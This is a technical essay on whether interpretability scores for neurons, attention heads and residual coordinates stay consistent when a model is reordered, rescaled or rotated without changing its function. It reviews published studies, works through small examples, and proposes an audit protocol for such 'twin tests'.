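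Models trained separately have much less in common. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. Ten of those pairs had opposite signs. Sweeney pushed each of the ten coordinates far from its normal value and did the same to its partner in the other model. The resulting logit changes had an average correlation of 0.185 when the partner moved in the opposite direction and −0.010 when it moved in the same direction. The signs thus help predict the effects of matched coordinates, but those effects are only weakly alike.

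### Measurements that don't select neurons

The 2026 preprints by Karasan and Cain show that the problem affects common summaries of activations as well as rankings. Reparameterizing a network changed Karasan's component counts and Cain's cosine similarities. Cain's transformation also mixed units, whereas the tests of neuron lists only rescaled and reordered them. But neither measurement identifies individual neurons, and a method could select the same subspace in both networks even though the cosines between activations differ. The results therefore don't show how often lists of neurons would fail to match.

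### Combinations and rotations that remain untested

The three studies of neurons, heads and coordinates leave a gap. Asiaee and Kim found failures by changing scales, but tested few of the scores common in neuron studies. Sweeney tested some of those scores, but only with reorderings and sign flips, which almost no method fails. Comparing a SwiGLU model with a twin whose MLP neurons are both reordered and rescaled would test the scores and the mapping together. Activation times gradient and single-neuron ablation should pass in theory, but none of the three studies checked whether rounding changes the top 50 or 500 neurons when thousands of scores are nearly equal.

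The tested scores are also deterministic, so these studies don't cover methods that rely on random sampling, such as estimates of Shapley values.

Rotations are the largest gap in the testing. A test on MLP neurons would be fairly simple, because rotating the residual stream leaves these neurons in place. A researcher would only have to rank them again in the rotated twin and compare the two lists directly.

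For residual coordinates, a researcher would have to compare subspaces instead of lists. Sweeney proved that a general rotation doesn't preserve lists of coordinates, but the proof doesn't establish how much the lists would disagree in a trained model. The amount of disagreement depends on how the activations are spread over the coordinates, and it could differ between layers. None of the three preprints measures it.

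## Does a failure count against the claim or only against the test?

When Kim rescaled the MLP neurons of TinyLlama, about 83 of the 128 top-ranked neurons in a typical layer were no longer in the top 128, although the model's outputs stayed the same. This could mean either that the original list described the weights rather than the computation, or that the list was sound and the rescaled twin is too artificial to count as evidence against it.

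### The case against the claim

Kim counts a failure against the claim. If a score changes while the function stays fixed, the function doesn't determine the score, so the score can't measure how much a component matters to the function. More data or more precise arithmetic wouldn't help, because even a perfectly measured score would differ between the two networks.

Karasan requires a statistic to be invariant if a researcher interprets it as a property of the function, but not if she presents it as a property of one chosen coordinate system. As a precedent, Karasan cites 2017 work by Dinh and colleagues on "sharpness", which describes how quickly a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. Some researchers used sharpness to explain why certain networks do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling changes a network's sharpness without changing its performance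 on new data.

The problem also affects comparisons of whole representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* examines small ReLU networks that solve XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. It computes the dot products between each network's activations on different inputs, then correlates them across networks. These dot products could be nearly uncorrelated for two networks with spare units that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated for two networks that computed different functions.

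The online essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* takes the argument furthest, examining what a researcher could still find if her tools had to give the same answer in every reversible coordinate system, including curved ones. Near any given input, a layer behaves like a matrix of slopes, and changing coordinates before and after the layer can turn that matrix into any other of the same size and rank. The rank, which is the number of independent directions that pass through the layer, is therefore the only local structure left. For example, if a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs depends on only 22 combinations of its inputs, this remains true in every coordinate system.

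The essay concedes that this is too little. We have so much freedom in choosing coordinates that we can always make a layer have few connections, so we learn nothing from finding few. Its author still expects such sparsity to matter and concludes that something must rule out some coordinate changes, perhaps the data, the initial weights or the training algorithm. Twin tests already rule out most coordinate changes, since they allow only those that the architecture permits.

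### The case against the test

Researchers usually make claims about trained networks, not about every set of weights that computes the same function. Training starts from a particular distribution of weights and changes them in particular ways. A method could therefore work on every trained network and still fail on a twin made by multiplying one neuron's weights by 100. Asiaee's pruning experiment fits this view, because variance chose units about as well as the output-based score until the network was rescaled.

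The defense of neurons in particular is that they form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues use this term for coordinates that features are more likely to align with because the architecture treats those axes differently from other directions. ReLU, for example, does this by acting on each neuron separately.

For ReLU layers, Theorem 3.3 of Godfrey and colleagues makes this precise. Each neuron's axis defines a ray that starts at zero and points in the direction of positive activation. Reordering and positive rescaling only exchange these rays. The theorem also shows that, conversely, if these transformations only exchange the rays in some finite set, every ray in that set lies along a neuron's axis, in the positive or negative direction.

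We can check the converse with two neurons. Suppose the set contains the ray through (1, 1). Rescaling the second neuron by c moves this ray to the one through (1, c). Each c gives a different ray, so no finite set can contain them all. Only a ray with a single nonzero coordinate avoids this.

If we count only changes that preserve the function, ReLU therefore singles out the neuron axes even by the standards of the first position, but only their directions. Rescaling moves points along a ray without changing the ray, so the theorem doesn't support a score that depends on a neuron's scale. Privileged axes could explain why a list of residual coordinates fails after a rotation, but not why Kim's list of neurons failed after a rescaling.

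### Evidence that the neuron axes matter

The theorem doesn't show that training puts anything meaningful on the axes. In 2022, Godfrey and colleagues tested whether training does this, using network dissection, which counts how many units in an image network match a concept from a fixed list. They rotated the activations of three networks in small steps, from the original axes to a random rotation, and counted the matching units at each step.

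In ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block, the number of units that matched a concept fell as the rotation grew. It stayed about the same in a version trained without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. This is good evidence that the nonlinear function makes the axes special, although the two networks without the ReLU also matched far fewer concepts in any basis. The method can only find concepts that people put on the list, so a direction with no match may still matter to the network.

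Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, asked separately whether the basis matters and whether training always arrives at the same one. To answer the first question, they took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer's pre-ReLU activations, froze that layer and retrained the others. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights.

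Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, matched their neurons one to one and measured how strongly the matched neurons correlated. The correlation hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones. Giving both networks the same two frozen early blocks raised the correlation considerably.

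Godfrey and colleagues had found partial agreement using a different test, in which they connected the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, it barely fell. Separately trained networks thus seem to share some of their axes, but not all. This doesn't weaken the defense against a twin test, because that test compares versions of one network, so only that network's own axes need to be special.

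These older results all come from image networks. The strongest recent evidence from a language model comes from Arora and colleagues (2026), who looked for small sets of coordinates that control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether replacing every coordinate outside a set with its mean left the behavior intact, and whether replacing only those inside the set removed it. Sets of MLP neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP layers' output vectors. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

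Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because their axes are privileged and the output vector's are not. The comparison supports this explanation but can't isolate it, because the two vectors also differ in other ways. For instance, each output coordinate sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. Comparing the neurons with random rotations of the same activations would test the explanation more directly.

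In another experiment, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a single neuron by various factors while the chat version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the 50 questions, some factor changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They had found this neuron with RelP, which rescaling doesn't affect, and they changed its activation relative to its own value. A rescaled twin should therefore give the same result.

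The evidence on the residual stream is less clear. Brown and colleagues cite one study that found unusually large values on particular residual coordinates, and another that found transformers can learn representations with no preferred axes in the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests for preferred axes by rotating a model's activations and measuring how well each axis lines up with the axes of other language models, a set of linguistic features, and brain scans of people reading the same 627 sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference on average, whereas privileged axes should line up best before any rotation. As its title indicates, the paper describes the axes as partially canonical. That would give residual coordinates some meaning of their own, but lining up with another model or a brain scan doesn't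 show that a coordinate affects the output.

### What training does to the scale

Training also favors some scales over others, which gives the second position a partial answer to rescaling. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights and bias w and outgoing weights v. Because rescaling the unit by c doesn't change the loss L, the derivative of L with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this gives

w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v = 0

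If gradient descent takes very small steps, ‖w‖² changes at a rate of −2w·∂L/∂w and ‖v‖² at a rate of −2v·∂L/∂v. The two rates are equal, so the imbalance

D = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖²

stays constant throughout training. A unit that starts out nearly balanced therefore stays nearly balanced, unless something other than plain gradient descent changes its weights.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. If its strength is λ, the imbalance shrinks too:

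D(t) = D(0) × e^(−2λt)

Suppose unit 1 of the four-unit network has ‖w‖ = 2 and ‖v‖ = 0.5. Its imbalance is 2² − 0.5² = 3.75 in the original and 0.4² − 2.5² = −6.09 in the twin. Weight decay would pull both toward zero. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this effect. The calculation is only approximate for language models, because Adam doesn't keep D constant.

Training can also enforce a standard scale directly. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) argues that a neuron's scale comes from redundancy in the weights rather than from the data or task, and adds a training term that reduces scale imbalance. For networks with one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives conditions under which choosing the smallest weights makes the dot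 products between activations unique for a given function.

Activations on a standard scale are reproducible, but they don't measure a unit's effect on the next layer. Suppose a unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, and let n be its mean activation divided by ‖w‖. After balancing, its mean activation is n√(‖w‖‖v‖), while the size of its mean contribution to the next layer is n‖w‖‖v‖. If unit A has n = 1 and ‖w‖‖v‖ = 4, and unit B has n = 3 and ‖w‖‖v‖ = 1, then B has the higher activation (3 compared with 2), but A makes the larger contribution (4 compared with 3).

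### How unbalanced are released models?

The eight public models that Kim balanced were text encoders and image transformers. The factors for their attention heads ranged from 0.837 to 1.077, so one matrix in a pair had between 0.70 and 1.16 times the norm of the other.

Imbalance of this size can affect a gradient ranking only slightly. Rescaling a pair of matrices by c multiplies their joint gradient norm by a factor between c and 1/c. With the most extreme c, 0.837, a head's score could fall by at most 16% or rise by at most 19%. Two heads could swap ranks only if the higher score were less than 1.195/0.837 ≈ 1.43 times the lower one.

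Kim concludes from the same figures that the scale in public models is already arbitrary. That is true in principle, but the imbalance in these models is smaller than the factors in Kim's tests, so the tests exaggerate what would happen to an unmodified model. The measurements also don't cover the up and down weights of SwiGLU neurons, which may be less balanced.

### Which twins occur in practice?

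A twin made by reordering a layer's neurons is as realistic as the original network. Networks normally start with independent random weights, so every ordering is equally likely, and the usual optimizers apply the same rule to each neuron. The same training procedure could therefore just as easily have produced the twin. If a method selects different neurons in the twin, even after the researcher maps them back to the original order, and neither randomness nor rounding explains the difference, the researcher can't dismiss the failure by calling the twin unrealistic.

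Larger rescalings and rotations come mainly from software that compresses models. Kim gives three examples:

- **Weight equalization** evens out the weights of neighboring layers. If a ReLU unit's largest incoming weight is 8 and its largest outgoing weight is 0.5, rescaling the unit by 1/4 makes both equal to 2. This factor is far outside the range that Kim found in public models.
- **Activation smoothing** moves scale out of activations that are hard to round accurately and into the weights that read them. For example, if one coordinate reaches 60 while the others stay near 1, the program can divide it by 10 and multiply the matching weights by 10.
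- **Slicing** rotates a model's internal vectors and then deletes some of the rows and columns of its weight matrices. The rotation preserves the function, but the deletion generally doesn't, so the model is an exact twin only between the two steps.

Karasan adds two methods that rotate the residual stream and absorb the rotation into the neighboring weights. QuaRot uses fixed rotations, while SpinQuant learns them. Residual coordinate 1,500 in a model compressed this way may have no counterpart in the original release.

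So how realistic a twin is depends on who will use the list. A researcher who studies only the weights that training produced has good reason to discount twins made with factors of 100. If she publishes the list for people who may work with compressed copies, she has to consider what compression does to the coordinates.

### Does breaking a symmetry cause a failure?

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that current definitions of interpretability don't explain how to test for it. They propose four symmetries that would lead to testable conditions.

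Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. They also object that it favors symmetries that make sense to people, so researchers may overlook parts of a model that matter but don't respect those symmetries.

The first objection also applies to twin tests. In Kim's pruning experiments, the choice between a model's list of important neurons and its twin's sometimes determined whether a classifier still worked and sometimes made almost no difference. So disagreement between twins shows that a failure is possible, but only a test of the intended use can show whether it happens.

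The second objection has less force here, because the transformations come from the architecture and not from human concepts. A related risk remains, because a researcher who ignored everything that depends on coordinates would miss a fact that matters to engineers. Unusually large values on a few coordinates make a model harder to compress, and a rotation can spread them out without changing what the model computes.

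### Three possible verdicts

What a failed test means depends on what the researcher claimed.

**The score is ill-defined** if a researcher presents it as a measure of importance to the function, but it changes even though every neuron keeps its identity. Raw gradient norms and activation variance fail this way under rescaling. The neurons on the list may still be important, but the score isn't good evidence that they are. Balancing the weights first would fix the scale, but then the claim would be about the balanced network.

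The claim holds relative to stated coordinates. "Ablating residual coordinate 1,500 has the largest effect of any single coordinate in the released model" can be true, and anyone with the same weights can check it. If it fails in a rotated twin, that shows only that the claim depends on the coordinate system. The researcher should name the exact version of the model and say whether she absorbed the normalization gains. If she also claims that the axes are natural for the model, she needs separate evidence, such as a comparison with random directions.

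The claim is about an effect on the function. If removing 50 particular neurons lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, it still does so even if the method that found them selects different neurons in the twin.

Such an effect doesn't show that the 50 neurons are the most important ones or the only ones that could produce it. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often describe the set they found as *the* mechanism, although other sets may work equally well. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

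The intended use also determines how much a failure matters. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier needs activations to be known only up to an invertible linear change and a shift. Steering a model toward a concept requires the right subspace, while editing a stored fact requires the individual coordinates. If a method finds the same subspace in a model and its rotated twin but ranks the coordinates differently, its results could still guide steering but would not justify editing one coordinate rather than another.

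## What should count as passing?

A method passes the twin test if it selects the same units in both networks, after the researcher maps the twin's units back to the original's. But the two sets can also match perfectly because the twin barely differs from the original, and they can differ because of random sampling or rounding. The researcher needs to run checks in a fixed order to tell these cases apart.

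### Kim's audit report

Kim's preprint has the most detailed published rules, written for scores that use gradients. Each audit produces a report with four main quantities. The table gives them for the four-unit network and its twin, with the units ranked by mean activation.

| Quantity | Definition | Four-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Largest change in any logit on any test input | 0 |
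| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ between the two sets of scores | −0.8 |
| Top-k overlap | Shared units divided by k | 1/2 for k = 2 |
| Decision change | Depends on how the researcher uses the scores | 1.1 |

For the last row, suppose an engineer deletes the two lowest-ranked units. The original's ranking leads her to delete units 3 and 4, which lowers the mean output by 4.9. The twin's ranking leads her to delete units 1 and 3, which lowers it by 6.

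Kim checks the outputs first, then compares the scores and the decisions, and finally repeats the comparison with a score that the transformation can't change. Kim recommends three ranges of rescaling factors: mild (0.5 to 2), medium (0.25 to 4) and aggressive (0.125 to 10). The verdict depends on when the decision changes:

- If it never changes, the researcher may present the result as evidence about the function, for the symmetry she tested.
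- If it changes only in the aggressive range, the function doesn't determine the result. She may still use it if she states a convention that fixes the scale.
- If it changes in the mild range, she should balance the weights first or choose another score.

These rules don't cover a decision that first changes in the medium range, how much disagreement to allow for random sampling, or how to test a reordering. Sweeney and Karasan fill some of these gaps. The remaining rules in the protocol below are inferences from the algebra, not published standards.

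### Check the outputs first

Kim requires a proof that the transformation preserves the function before anyone runs the test, because an approximate symmetry would confuse every later comparison and can pass a numerical check. Suppose a researcher rescales a GELU unit by 1.01, which does not exactly preserve the function. If the unit's input sum was originally 1, its activation in the supposed twin is 0.8522 instead of the required 0.8498. With an outgoing weight of 0.05, the next layer's sum changes by only about 0.0001.

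Kim's sample code accepts logit differences up to 0.01 and changes in up to 0.1% of predictions, and Kim notes that users may tighten these limits. Sweeney's limit for logit differences is about 0.0001. Neither logit limit suits every model. The logits of Sweeney's correct twins differed by up to 0.000128, slightly over Sweeney's limit. In Kim's 66 main audits of text classifiers, the largest logit difference was 0.0000153, so a limit of 0.01 would accept an error about 650 times larger. But for GPT-2-medium, the difference reached 0.00645 and no predictions changed.

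The tolerance should depend on the number format. Between 16 and 32, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.000002 apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they are 0.125 apart, so a limit of 0.0001 would fail any two values in that range that differ at all. Kim and Sweeney both run their checks in single precision and turn off TF32, a faster mode that rounds more coarsely.

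The researcher can repeat the check in double precision to find out whether a difference is only rounding. Rounding errors shrink by a factor of about 500 million, while an error from a wrongly transformed weight stays the same size.

For rescaling, she can avoid rounding by using powers of two as the scaling factors. Computers store these numbers in binary, so multiplying by 8 or 1/8 changes only the exponent, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. If both networks add their numbers in the same order, their outputs should match to the last digit.

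Sweeney compared logits on five short prompts, which is enough to expose a badly wrong transformation. But a mistake in a ReLU unit's outgoing weights has no effect on prompts where the unit outputs zero. It is safer to compare outputs on all the inputs the method uses to score units.

If the two models' outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the test is void. Kim warns against reporting such a run as a failure of the method, because the transformation is broken.

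### Check that the twin differs enough

Every deterministic method passes if the twin has the same weights as the original. After a random reordering, raw overlap should fall to about the chance level, which is about one shared position or none for 50 neurons out of 3,072. A raw overlap of 0.9 would suggest that the program moved only about a tenth of the units.

Raw overlap can't show whether a rescaling was strong enough, because the units stay in place. The researcher also needs a control score that rescaling should change, such as mean activation. Each unit's mean in the twin, divided by its mean in the original, should equal the recorded factor, and the top-k set should change. In Asiaee's tests, activation variance served as this control. If variance had selected the same units in the rescaled twins, the output-based score's perfect result would have been weak evidence that rescaling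 doesn't affect it.

A rotation of the residual stream doesn't change the activations of MLP neurons, so a control score for these neurons has to use their incoming weights. The largest single incoming weight is one option, because a rotation generally changes it. The usual norm of those weights won't work, because a rotation preserves it.

Kim also recommends a control that should be the same in both models, such as the effect of ablation. If the most important units by ablation are clearly different in the twin, the mapping or the code is probably wrong.

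### Require exact agreement unless noise explains the difference

The twin computes exactly the same function as the model, and the rule for mapping back is exact, so an equivariant method has a mapped overlap of exactly 1 in the absence of rounding, ties and randomness. Kim similarly treats any change beyond numerical tolerance as dependence on coordinates. A researcher who accepts a lower overlap has to show that these effects account for the difference.

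The experimenter should measure the noise on the original model alone. Estimating it from differences between the model and its twin would count dependence on coordinates as noise.

Rounding is the only source of noise in a deterministic method, so a passing result can include only swaps between neurons whose scores are nearly tied at the cutoff. There should be no swaps when the twin is rescaled by powers of two, because that adds no rounding error.

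A method that samples at random needs several runs with different seeds on each network. If the method is equivariant, the twin's sets, once mapped back, come from the same distribution as the original's. Suppose she has five sets from each network. She can test whether they differ as follows:

1. Compute the average overlap between sets from the same network, and subtract the average overlap between sets from different networks.
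2. Repeat the calculation for every way of splitting the ten sets into two groups of five. There are 126 ways.
3. See where the true split ranks. If it has the largest difference of all, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/126, or about 0.8%.

With three runs per network, there are only ten ways to split the six runs into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 10% of the time. The researcher should also report the overlap among runs on the original model. If two of those runs share only 60% of their important neurons, the test could easily miss a mild dependence on coordinates.

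The noise measurement has to use the same quantity as the test. Karasan's procedure uses a component count to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. A new random seed changed about 6% of the counts but none of 1,200 decisions, so allowing for 6% noise in the decisions would have been too lenient. Reparameterization changed a median of 26% of decisions.

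Karasan also used a control to find which step caused the failure. The procedure normally standardizes the activations, then compares their variances along the principal directions with those of a shuffled copy. When Karasan only centered the activations, reparameterization left the observed variances exactly the same, but the count still changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. The shuffled copy, which depends on the coordinates, was therefore the cause.

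### Why a fixed cutoff fails

Some scores that depend on scale would pass a simpler test, such as requiring an overlap of 0.75. The table gives Kim's mean top-3 overlaps for attention heads ranked by raw gradient norm.

| Model and task | Mild factors | Aggressive factors |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.787 | 0.512 |
| ELECTRA, film reviews | 0.736 | 0.444 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.701 | 0.424 |
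| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.625 | 0.444 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.597 | 0.431 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.583 | 0.361 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.556 | 0.375 |

With mild factors and a cutoff of 0.75, the gradient norm passes on DistilBERT and fails on every other model, although it depends on scale in the same way in all of them. With medium factors it would also fail on DistilBERT, because the mean overlap there was 0.605.

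The mean of 0.787 also doesn't show how often the list changed. The share of mild DistilBERT audits that changed the list could be anywhere from 21%, if every changed list lost all three of its heads, to 64%, if each lost only one.

A fixed cutoff can also reject a sound method. If two runs of an equivariant method with different seeds on the original model share 60% of their units, runs on the model and its twin will also share about 60%, and a cutoff well above that would reject the method.

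### What each claim has to satisfy

The table gives the passing result for each kind of claim, apart from measured noise.

| Transformation | Claim | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | List of neurons | Same list after mapping back |
| Rescaling hidden units | List of neurons | Same list, with no mapping needed |
| Signed permutation of the residual stream | List of residual coordinates | Same list after mapping back |
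| Signed permutation of the residual stream | Direction | Same direction after restoring order and signs |
| General rotation of the residual stream | List of residual coordinates | **No valid comparison** |
| General rotation of the residual stream | Subspace | All principal angles zero after mapping back |
| General rotation of the residual stream | List of MLP neurons | Same list, with no mapping needed |
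| General mixing inside attention heads | List of coordinates within a head | **No valid comparison** |
| General mixing inside attention heads | List of heads | Same list |
| Any that matches units one to one | Effect of ablating particular units | Same effect from ablating their counterparts |

"No valid comparison" is a separate outcome from failing. Sweeney proves that after a general rotation, a list of residual coordinates has no counterpart in the twin. Kim proves a similar result for the coordinates shared by two matrices that matter only through their product. Unless the mixing matrix only reorders and rescales these coordinates, no relabeling can match all their contributions to the product. A researcher could compute an overlap between the two lists of position numbers, but it wouldn't measure agreement. She should report that the lists aren't comparable and compare subspaces or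 whole heads instead.

### How many transformations, and how strong?

A method is equivariant only if it passes for every allowed transformation, so one clear failure refutes equivariance, while passing a few tests is weaker evidence for it. Sweeney used 20 random transformations in the larger sweeps and three per condition when checking which symmetries an architecture allows.

If a method passes n randomly drawn transformations, the 95% upper limit on the share that it would fail is

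1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If there are no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63% after three passes, 14% after 20 and 5% after 59. This limit applies only to transformations drawn in the same way as those tested, so passing 20 mild rescalings does not establish a limit on the failure rate for strong ones.

Random factors may also miss the rescalings that would change the list. A more demanding test leaves the k selected units unchanged and rescales all the others, by 8 in one twin and by 1/8 in another. The results for the four-unit network with k = 2 follow.

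| Score | Original set | Other units × 8 | Other units × 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | {1, 2} | {3, 4} | {1, 2} |
| Gradient | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| Contribution | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | {2, 3} |

Mean activation and gradient each pass one test and fail the other because rescaling changes them in opposite directions, so the researcher needs both twins.

A researcher should report the lowest overlap as well as the median. The raw gradient ranking agreed perfectly in at least one of Kim's 66 audits, so someone who ran only that audit would have passed the ranking. If a method uses random sampling, the lowest of 20 overlaps will be below average by chance alone, so the researcher should compare it with the lowest of 20 overlaps between runs on the original model.

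Reporting each rescaling strength separately also helps readers who consider strong rescaling artificial. Even Kim's mild range is much wider than the imbalance in public models, so it would be useful to add a fourth range that uses the factors measured in those models.

### Compare the decisions too

Kim considers comparing decisions the most important step, because decisions can change while a ranking stays almost the same. One of Kim's tests involves gradient clipping, which shrinks a training example's gradient if its norm is above a limit. After aggressive rescaling, the ranking of examples by gradient norm had a mean correlation of 0.998 with the original ranking, but the norms had grown about 3.5 times and the clipping decision changed for 19% of examples. A method that selects every neuron above a fixed score can likewise select different neurons even when the ranking barely changes.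 Kim therefore also reports the ratio of the mean scores in the two networks.

Sets that overlap little can also give similar accuracy when removed. Kim pruned LoRA adapters for classifying film reviews by removing the lowest-ranked quarter of their components. The sets chosen from the original and the twin had a median Jaccard index of only 0.401, but the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 percentage points. In an image transformer, by contrast, accuracy was 15.75% after removing the 22 highest-ranked of 144 heads on the original's list and 89.62% after removing those on the twin's.

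A failed test is still a failure when the difference in accuracy is small, because a small difference shows only that the disagreement did little harm in that use.

### Useless scores that pass

A method that gives every unit a score of 1 produces the same scores in every twin. Because all the units tie, a program that breaks ties by position selects the same units in a rescaled twin. In a reordered twin, the overlap after matching corresponding units falls to chance, but agreement is perfect again if the researcher breaks ties by the units' original positions. The researcher should therefore report how many units tie at the cutoff.

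Random scores can also pass. With a fixed seed, each position gets the same random number in both networks, so a rescaled twin gives the same list of important neurons. Reordering the units exposes the problem, which is a good reason to combine reordering and rescaling in one twin.

Other useless scores pass even that combined test. If ablation ranks the units identically in both networks, the reversed ranking is also identical in both, yet it puts the least important units first. For ReLU units, the share of inputs on which a unit is active also passes, but a unit can be active on every input and have no effect on the output because its outgoing weights are zero.

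Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a similar weakness in metrics for how well a text description fits a neuron. For a neuron that responds only to dogs and cats, one common metric, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description, gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues made correct descriptions too narrow by removing half their labels, or too broad by adding labels, and checked whether each metric's score fell. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests, and the researchers consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

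A twin test needs a similar companion test in which the answer should change. The researcher can set the outgoing weights of a top-ranked neuron to zero, so that it no longer affects the output, and run the method again. In the four-unit network, doing this to unit 3 lowers its contribution from 4 to 0, so the top two become units 1 and 2. The constant score, the seeded random score and the share of positive activations don't change, and the reversed ranking puts unit 3 first.

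A score can pass both tests and still rank the remaining units badly. In discussing the twin test, Kim notes that invariance doesn't guarantee a useful selection. To show that the selected units matter, the researcher has to ablate them and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size. She should measure the damage before any retraining, because Asiaee's image transformer recovered its accuracy with retraining even after losing randomly chosen units.
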